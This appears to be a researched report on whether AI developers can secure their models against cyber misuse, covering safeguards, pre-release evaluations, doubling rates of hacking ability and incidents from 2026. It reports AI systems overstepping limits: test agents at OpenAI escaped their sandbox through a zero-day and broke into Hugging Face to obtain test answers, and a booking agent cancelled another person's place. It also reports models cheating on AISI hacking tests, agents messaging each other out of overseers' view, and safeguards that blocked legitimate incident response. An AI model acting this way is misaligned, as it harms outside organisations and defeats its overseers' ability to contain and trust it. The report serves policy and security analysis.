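# Whether AI developers have the capacity to secure their tools against cyber misuse

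## What securing an AI tool against misuse involves

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code, and the best of them can find security flaws in it. Programmers use that ability to repair software, while criminals and state-backed hackers use it to break into computers. Cyber misuse means a person deliberately using an AI tool to attack computer systems. Securing a tool against it covers everything a company does to make such attacks harder to carry out or easier to catch.

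The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It could not establish whether AI has made attacks larger or more damaging overall. In a case from November 2025, an AI company reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in a break-in, with people making only the critical decisions.

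### Models, flaws and fixes

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer, often the same company, is the organisation that offers it to users or builds a product on it.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can read, log or refuse each request, and can close the account behind it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, alter them and run the model on their own machine, where the developer cannot monitor its use. With some skill, they can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer built in. A developer can correct a hosted model for every user at once, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

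An AI agent is a model connected to software tools. Whereas a chatbot answers questions, an agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, opening files, running programs, visiting websites and trying again when something fails. That matters for hacking because a break-in takes many steps, from choosing a target and finding a way in to spreading through the network and taking or destroying something.

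A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. A patch is the maker's correction. In its account of the protections on Fable 5, one of its most capable public models, Anthropic points out that an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from the patch itself or from the public report of the flaw. Users who are slow to install the patch may then be more exposed than before.

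A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Developers limit who gets access, watch for suspicious use, ban accounts and train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards.

### What counts as misuse

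Press coverage of AI and hacking in 2026 has tended to conflate three kinds of event that call for different remedies. One is misuse, in which a person with access to a model uses it to attack someone else's systems.

Attackers can also break into the AI company itself. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the American standards agency, distinguishes unauthorised access, in which an intruder gets at the weights or code without permission, from unauthorised use, such as a customer jailbreaking a model. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes an example of a break-in from July 2026. Security researchers at a firm named Hacktron used Claude to exploit a bug in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum. They found sign-in tokens belonging to OpenAI employees, which let them read files in the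 company's private code. People familiar with that code did not think it contained model weights. The researchers stopped, told OpenAI, and did no evident damage. This was therefore hardly misuse in NIST's sense, which requires an intent to harm, but a criminal could have followed the same route.

The remaining kind of event has no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skill. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they escaped through a zero-day in the software that separated them from the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, about 700 agents took part, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged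 that their models entered real systems without permission during research or testing. Those three companies blamed test environments left connected to the internet by mistake.

Something similar can happen on a small scale. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an Australian who was fourth on a waiting list and asked his agent whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking software let it cancel other people's places, so it removed the person at the front and then could not put them back.

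This section is about misuse, but the other two affect it. A thief who copies the weights escapes every safeguard the developer runs on its own servers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability, so none of them failed. What happened next is therefore a fair indication of what a person could do with such a model after stealing it or jailbreaking it completely.

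### Why it is hard to prevent

Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and attacking it. A bank's engineer and a thief can give the same program to the same model and ask where it is weak. The capability is dual use, meaning that it serves attack and defence equally well. Later steps overlap too. Companies hire professional testers to break in before criminals do, and those testers write exploits, steal passwords and move from machine to machine because their job is to imitate an attack. Anthropic says the difference lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

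The text of a request rarely shows whether the user intends harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that an attacker can split a task into harmless-looking requests or spread it across several accounts. Checking identities helps, but people forge credentials and change employers, and a respectable organisation may have a dishonest employee.

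Safeguards can also block legitimate work by mistake, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July break-in. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that this required submitting many real attack commands, and that the safeguards on the hosted models blocked the requests. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

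Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Yet Anthropic's published list for Fable 5 classifies log analysis and incident response as benign, and treats any block on them as a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard stops. The written policy supported Hugging Face's work, but the safeguards could not distinguish its staff from the attacker. This is one company's experience in one emergency, and it does not show how often safeguards block defenders. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

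When a developer tightens its safeguards, it stops more attackers but also sends more defenders elsewhere. Anthropic chose to tighten, and deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. A developer's safeguards don't stop an attacker who has moved to an open-weight model, which Bengio and colleagues list among the main limits of this kind of defence.

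### The chain of work

Preventing misuse is a series of jobs, each of which depends on what the one before it produced. NIST sets out seven objectives for developers, and the Frontier Model Forum describes much the same work from the companies' side. Put together and applied to hacking, they come to roughly this:

| Step | The work | What it gives the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Size the threat | Work out who might misuse the model, how, and what it would add to the tools they already have | A list of dangerous abilities to test for |
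| Test the model | Measure those abilities before release, with the safeguards off | A judgement of how strong the safeguards must be |
| Block | Train the model to refuse, and add classifiers | A protected version for testers to attack |
| Test the safeguards | Have skilled people try to jailbreak the protected version | Holes to repair, and a sense of which abilities are too risky to offer everyone |
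| Vet users | Check who the defenders are that need those abilities | A set of known users, whose activity staff can judge in context |
| Monitor | Look for patterns that no single request gives away, and ban abusers | A picture of which groups want the model, and so how well to guard it |
| Protect the weights | Stop outsiders and employees from copying the model | Confidence that the other safeguards still count, and a record of attempted thefts |
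| Report | Tell other companies, governments and the public what happened | Evidence for sizing the next threat |

The table lists tasks in order of dependence, but the work doesn't always follow that order. Protecting the weights comes late in the table but has to start early. NIST advises developers whose safety plans rely on keeping a model secret to build it only once they have the risk of theft under control, and to slow or halt development if that risk grows. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

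If testers do not push a model hard enough and so underrate its hacking ability, its safeguards will be too weak, and the people testing those safeguards may well look in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders, by adding supporting software, drew more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had measured. NIST advises developers to allow for the gap between the effort of their own testers and the effort a determined attacker could make, and to leave more room for error where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. If a developer still cannot manage the risk, NIST advises it to change or delay the release. NIST also concedes that a company could follow all of this advice and still see its model misused.

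The developer has most of the responsibility for securing an AI tool, since it knows the model best and decides how to release it. Deployers also affect the risk through choices such as which tools to connect and which customers to serve. When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer doesn't monitor the traffic, so the firm must detect and block misuse itself.

### Capacity, and two tests of keeping pace

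Institutional capacity is the people, money, computing power, time, information and authority an organisation needs to do a task reliably and repeatedly. A company that does every job in the chain once, for one important release, may still lack the capacity to keep doing them.

Securing an AI tool requires specialists with an unusual mix of skills. The Frontier Model Forum wants safeguard testers who know both how to attack an AI model and how real hacking works, and it acknowledges that human review of suspicious accounts is slow and hard to expand. Money and computing power limit how much a company can screen. More traffic raises costs and slows answers, and a smaller screening model saves money but makes more mistakes. Time is also short because new models keep coming, and some of the cheapest detectors, which read a model's internal activity while it works, typically need retraining for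 every new version.

A rich company can still lack the capacity to secure its AI tools, partly because information is harder to buy than other resources. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about attackers. They also judge that some protections against the theft of model weights, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

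Authority means that somebody can act on bad news even when doing so sets back the developer's other work. After the July break-in, OpenAI put strict controls on its research systems and acknowledged that these would slow its research. A safety team that can only recommend such a step has less capacity than one that can order it, even if both have the same staff and budget.

OpenAI drew the lesson that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". Most people in the field would agree, but the statement is too vague to check unless it is broken into two narrower tests.

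One measure is whether safeguards are ready when a capability ships, which means comparing the date people could first use it with the date its safeguards passed their own tests. There is very little room for delay. The Hacktron researchers began on July 23 with a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security workers, and could not get their exploit to work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day, Mint reports, the researchers had a working attack. The public release date can also be too late a starting point, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

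A company can also pass this test by blocking legitimate work along with misuse. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service after withdrawing it, it expected to block exploit writing and professional penetration testing until it had better ways of limiting them to people it could trust. Without that vetting in place, legitimate testers were blocked too.

The other test is whether the company closes cases as fast as they arrive. A case might be a reported jailbreak, a suspicious account or a defender's application for access, and closing it means repairing the hole, deciding about the account or answering the applicant. If 50 cases arrive each week and the staff close 40, then 520 are waiting after a year, even though the company can truthfully report closing more than 2,000. An outsider therefore needs to know how many cases arrived, how many are still open and how old the oldest is. It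 also helps to know how many closed cases had to be reopened, because a team under pressure can shorten its queue by doing the work badly.

OpenAI's clean-up after the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that such a queue can last more than two months. The break-in ended on July 13, and OpenAI then reviewed what its models had done elsewhere. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected, Tom's Guide reports. It expected to notify more.

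## How large the threat is and how fast it grows

How fast safeguards have to improve depends on how quickly models get better at hacking and how much of that skill attackers already use. Hacking skill is easier to measure than its use in attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked it since 2023 and publishes many of its results. Evidence about real attacks comes mostly from security companies and journalists, who see only part of what happens.

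### Scoring a simulated attack

AISI's more demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with vulnerabilities for an AI agent to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the range's attack as 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could have broken in.

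The score is the number of steps the agent completes, averaged over several runs, usually ten. The agent must complete the steps in order, so if it gets stuck after step 11, it scores 11 for that run even if it could have completed many later steps. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Companies charge for model use by the token.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the model. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

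| Model | Results published (2026) | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a test range for attacks on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before, including the early version of Mythos Preview. Developers therefore can't assume that a test result still holds after more work on the same model.

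Kimi K3's single complete run came only three months after Mythos Preview's first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had announced that it would release the model's weights within days.

Attempting an attack with an AI model is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models from China. Twenty hours of a human expert's time would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. These costs aren't directly comparable, because the expert would complete the attack and all four models got only partway.

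The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends it, the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the range's designers made sure an attack could succeed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but was unsure about well-defended ones.

AISI's blog listed no newer range results by late November, but the security lab Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September on its own set of 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evasion score rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

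### How fast the ability doubles

To estimate the speed of progress, AISI uses a larger set of self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a flaw in it. It labels each task with the time a human expert would need. Over a third of these times come from timing experts on the tasks, and the rest are estimates. AISI then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, which here means the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

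In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the faster trend. In May AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

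Those estimates all limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI chose so that it could compare old models with new ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month figure would give a doubling about every three months, or a seventeenfold rise in a year. AISI does not make that calculation, and it fitted the steeper trend to a shorter period, so three months is only a rough guide.

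Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test a new kind of safeguard. Even at the slower estimate, in which task length doubles every 4.7 months, the best models will by then manage tasks about 2.4 times as long as when the work began. The developer therefore has to design the safeguard for the models that will exist when it is finished.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. In May the longest task took a human 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is probably longer than any task AISI has tested directly. Other researchers get similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling every 5.7 months since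 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software engineering, imply a doubling about every 4.2 months.

Models also cheat, which can make scores too high. AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating, and every model it checked tried to cheat in the hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, so cheating is a poor explanation for the growth in scores.

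### One hacker and 1,200 websites

The hacker behind a campaign in autumn 2026 left the control panels open to the internet, which gives an unusually close view of what a criminal can do with such models.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for exposed copies of Cairn, free software that divides a problem among several AI agents. Cairn's author says it was not meant for hacking. From about October 2, Fagerland found some two dozen copies in criminal use and could follow the work as it happened. One user had stolen a large amount of credit card data, and another was trying to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland gave the findings to Reuters, which identified the victims from the most prolific hacker's records. NDTV carried the Reuters story.

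That hacker wrote in Chinese and had started on September 25 with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents looked for a way to run their own code on each shop's server, then tried to install a web shell, a hidden page through which an intruder can return. The aim was lasting access to shops and payment systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100.

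Some of the work impressed Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades. At one large company the agents found nothing wrong with the public application, so they searched digital records for other machines connected with it. They came across a control panel, noticed a subtle weakness in how it processed data, and after hours of trial and error reported that they had made the server run their commands.

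The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. The other companies in the records did not reply to Reuters, which could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. For most of the 100 breaches, the public evidence is the agents' own records of their work.

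Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The arithmetic is simple:

- 100 successes in 1,200 attempts is about one in twelve.
- $5,000 divided by 100 breaches is $50 a breach.
- $5,000 divided by 1,200 sites is about $4 for each site tried.

*ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian account of the NorForge report, gives roughly similar figures: an average of about $5 per task, including failed ones, and more than 1,100 attack projects across 14 control panels. However, NorForge had no billing records, and Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* repeats its warning that the cost estimate covers only the use of AI. The estimate leaves out other costs of an attack, such as the hacker's time.

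Better security protects the shops that have it, but it will hardly make this kind of attack too expensive to attempt. If shops became twice as hard to break into, so that one attempt in 24 succeeded, a breach would cost the attacker about $100. The success rate would have to fall to one in 1,200 for a breach to cost $5,000. A safeguard that only makes AI more expensive has the same problem, since a tenfold price rise would bring the cost to $500 a breach.

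Checking for break-ins would cost the defenders much more than the attack cost. If each of the 1,200 owners paid someone $50 to spend an hour checking the site's logs, the total would be $60,000, twelve times what the attacker spent, and about eleven in twelve owners would find only a failed attempt. Owners could run similar agents against their own sites, presumably at a similar price, and find the vulnerabilities before an attacker does. But a small shop would have to know to do this and then pay for the repairs.

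The agents also saved the hacker a great deal of labour. A successful break-in took about 23 hours on average, so 100 of them come to 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks. The campaign took about three weeks because many agents worked at once.

Based on the name of a software component in the records, Fagerland thinks the hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. If so, Anthropic's safeguards on its Claude models had little chance to stop the attack, because the hacker was using another company's model.

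### The ARTEX attacks

On October 21, Microsoft described a campaign against hundreds of organisations, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. Microsoft attributed the attacks to Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state, and said the group had automated them with a tool called ARTEX. A Chinese engineer had put ARTEX online on July 26 as a free tool for authorised security testing, so state-linked hackers were using it on a large scale within three months of its release.

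A user of ARTEX, an AI attack framework, names a target, and a model breaks the job into goals that the software can check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that some agents plan the next steps, others carry them out, and another writes a report with instructions for repeating the attack. The techniques are old. In one attack, Storm-0940 tried likely passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts, with more than 151,000 failed attempts at a rate of up to 2,900 a minute. It went from choosing targets to holding an account with special privileges in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords and keys to taking data from a Microsoft cloud vault in five minutes.

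Criminals have used software to guess passwords for many years, so the number of guesses is hardly evidence of what AI adds. The speed at which an attack moves from one stage to the next is better evidence. When ARTEX gets into one system, it immediately sends more agents on to the next stage, whereas a human team might have stopped to read the results and decide what to do.

ARTEX also shows how little one AI company can do alone. The tool works with almost any model, including open-weight ones whose protections somebody has removed. According to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), Microsoft therefore warned that no single provider's safeguards limit ARTEX and no single company's records reveal all of its activity. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, but others had already copied it. In November the security company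 Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants. Censys found about 815 installations with a control panel open to the internet, though legitimate researchers may have been running some.

By November 25, Microsoft had named six Chinese and North Korean groups that used the tool. They included Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted calls and texts.

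ARTEX does not conceal its activity, which gives defenders one advantage for now. Its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in a company's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future ones may be quieter.

### How much harm AI has added

The autumn campaigns don't settle whether AI has made attacks worse overall, a question Bengio and colleagues left open. Answering it requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without AI, and victims often can't tell whether AI helped the intruder. A hundred hacked shop websites might be a hundred extra crimes, or an ordinary scanning program might have broken into some of them anyway.

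The public cases aren't a fair sample either. AI companies decide which abuses to publish, and security companies have products to sell. Microsoft's advice on ARTEX, for example, included switching on a feature of its own security product. Some reports also leave out the information needed to judge the damage. Kiến Thức notes that when Microsoft described attacks on banks and other financial firms by a criminal group called Storm-3358, it didn't say how many break-ins succeeded or estimate the losses.

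Published cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because researchers mostly catch careless hackers. Fagerland could watch only those who had left Cairn exposed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of the attacker's agent sessions from a compromised server, which showed them how he had breached the companies. A more careful attacker might have left no sessions to recover. Published cases probably make the typical attack look more dramatic than it is, and they may also make such attacks look rarer than they are.

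Decoy systems give a somewhat less selective picture because they record anyone who contacts them. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoys, some of which posed as AI services, received requests from agents that contained records of ARTEX campaigns. In the largest campaign, the hackers stole keys to AI models and used them to search for more keys. Even $50 a breach would overestimate those attackers' costs, because someone else was paying for the tokens. Decoys show that people are using the tools, but they provide little evidence of the damage because they have no real business or customers to harm.

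Estimates of how much AI helps also vary widely. Gambit Security studied a Russian-speaking gang that had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that many of the commands failed at first. Gambit's threat intelligence director still thought AI had made the gang "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At that speed, a gang that could manage ten break-ins a month without AI would manage up to fifteen with it. That is a real increase, but the scale is far smaller than in the Cairn campaign, in which one person tried 1,200 sites.

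Both accounts could be accurate. AI may mainly save skilled hackers time, whereas the OALABS attacker often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. The tools also changed during the year. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still found that a human was typically involved throughout. Fagerland had made a similar assumption until he watched the Cairn agents.

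In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about the threat from AI. AISI says that the jump in ability it measured in April prompted international warnings. Attacks since then are at least consistent with those warnings. In September Gambit documented a spree driven by AI agents, with break-ins at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records. An attack using the ARTEX tool later forced the European Commission to shut down two staff applications. Intruders also stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, apparently with help from the same tool, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

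These cases make it hard to argue that the danger is still hypothetical, but the total harm remains unknown. Developers have better evidence about how fast the threat develops. Models' hacking ability doubles within months, and attackers can put a new tool to use within about three months. Safeguards have to match both speeds, however large the total harm is.

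## Testing a model's hacking ability before release

Before releasing a model, a developer measures how well the model can hack and compares the result with a limit it set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among member companies to describe how they do this. The developer picks the attacks that matter, sets thresholds, builds tasks, gets the best performance it can out of the model, and then decides whether the model is too dangerous to release.

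### Choosing attacks and setting thresholds

Testing starts with threat modelling, or working out who might misuse the model and how. A team usually begins with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a repeat of NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread to companies around the world in 2017. The team breaks the attack into steps and looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today. If few criminals can find new flaws in well-maintained software, a model that finds them removes a bottleneck, so the developer should test for that ability first. Help with phishing emails matters less if criminals already write good ones.

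Next the developer needs a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. It could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on expected harm, which would be the best guide but is very hard to estimate. Most companies use capability as a compromise. Their thresholds mostly cover the ability to help a person with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack and the ability to run a whole attack without human help.

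The Forum's report gives the wording that three leading developers used in January 2026:

| Developer | Threshold, in its own words |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "The ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
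| OpenAI, Critical | Builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-secured critical systems with no human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a broad goal |

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

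These thresholds are all qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that they don't agree on what a well-secured target is. Two honest companies could therefore disagree about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

The frameworks also contain little about highly skilled attackers, although the Forum thinks these attackers may be able to do the most harm. This gap looks worse after the ARTEX campaigns, in which state-linked groups used AI to speed up attacks they already knew how to carry out.

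### Building tasks and getting the best performance

The most common test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. These exercises are easy to repeat and score, but some solutions are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them. The exercises also don't test whether a model can decide what to go after, as a real attacker must.

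Cyber ranges, such as the simulated company network that AISI uses, test whether a model can link many steps, though usually nobody is defending the network. Question-and-answer tests measure knowledge and make models easy to compare until every model scores near the top. None of these tests measures how much a model would help a person. A developer can measure this with a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another with a search engine. Such trials are slower and need volunteers.

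Companies also choose different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited, and it names only one company for each of seven of them. One of the two shared benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, measures ordinary programming more than hacking.

The tester then has to draw out the model's full ability, since an attacker will try to do the same. That means switching off safeguards, supplying hacking tools and allowing plenty of computing time. Computing time alone can change the result greatly, as AISI found when it raised its token limit. A developer that allows too little could honestly report that a model is below a threshold, while a patient attacker could get the same model to perform above it. Yet METR found that only seven of twelve published safety policies commit to drawing out a model's full ability.

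The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as whether the model can find a zero-day, write complex malware or attack a hardened target much better than existing tools can. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination proves that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The decision on Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations because it said the model was "strikingly capable" at hacking, according to Fortune (2026).

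Anthropic's main evidence came from real software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos*, an analysis from a policy group, recounts that the model found zero-days in major software, including bugs that had survived decades of review, and exploited some of them. This is better evidence than a capture-the-flag score because the model could not have learned the answers in training if nobody knew them. It also fits Anthropic's own threshold closely, since the full wording gives the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as an example. (An exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence.)

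The evidence was weaker on whether the model could carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's independent test only partly supported Anthropic, because the simulated network the model took over had no defenders. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer might have depended on whether that network counted as "reasonably hardened".

Withholding the model was still a reasonable choice. Anthropic could have released it later, with the loss of some months of sales, if it had overestimated the danger, but it could not have undone break-ins that followed from releasing the model too early. Defenders would have lost more from a complete ban, but Anthropic gave some of them access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software.

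Americans for Responsible Innovation had fewer doubts about Anthropic's decision than about how much could depend on it. Anthropic had acted voluntarily, and little would have compelled a rival to do the same. Outside experts also expected competitors and open-weight models to catch up soon. They were roughly right, since Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in July.

The same analysis contrasts this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity and released, allegedly without some of the safeguards that critics believed the rating required. Even when a company agrees that its model has crossed a threshold, people may disagree about what the company must do as a result.

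### Have nine companies moved their thresholds?

According to a caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". If that were true, thresholds would be nearly useless.

The numbers probably come from METR, which in December 2025 counted twelve companies with published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR didn't count how many companies had moved their thresholds, so its figure doesn't support the second half of the caption.

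Some companies have loosened their safety commitments. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This was above xAI's threshold, but the company argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent, just below the threshold. The threshold concerned honesty, but a company could make the same argument about a threshold for hacking.

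Anthropic had promised to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain ability. Model Republic calls Anthropic's later change to that promise the most important case, because current law can't deal with it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers write their own frameworks.

A company can also weaken its safeguards without changing a threshold. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some frameworks let a developer reduce its protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk when an equally dangerous one is already available. That may be correct for each release, but if every company reasons this way, they could all lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

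A broader review by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had similar results. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results as a general retreat. But the grades covered safety as a whole and relied largely on public documents. The evidence shows that several companies have loosened or reinterpreted their commitments, but not that all nine have.

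### When the tests attacked real companies

Testing a model's full hacking ability means turning off the safeguards on a system that is good at hacking. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations.

OpenAI had the longest warning: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates its agents' first unintended internet access to May 26, during training. The agents had also begun leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of that service in early July didn't understand what it meant. They repaired the service and restarted the hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and from July 10 they worked their way into Hugging Face.

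Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. OpenAI's investigators linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and on July 21 the company notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly. The disclosure was quick, but the alert came nearly eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

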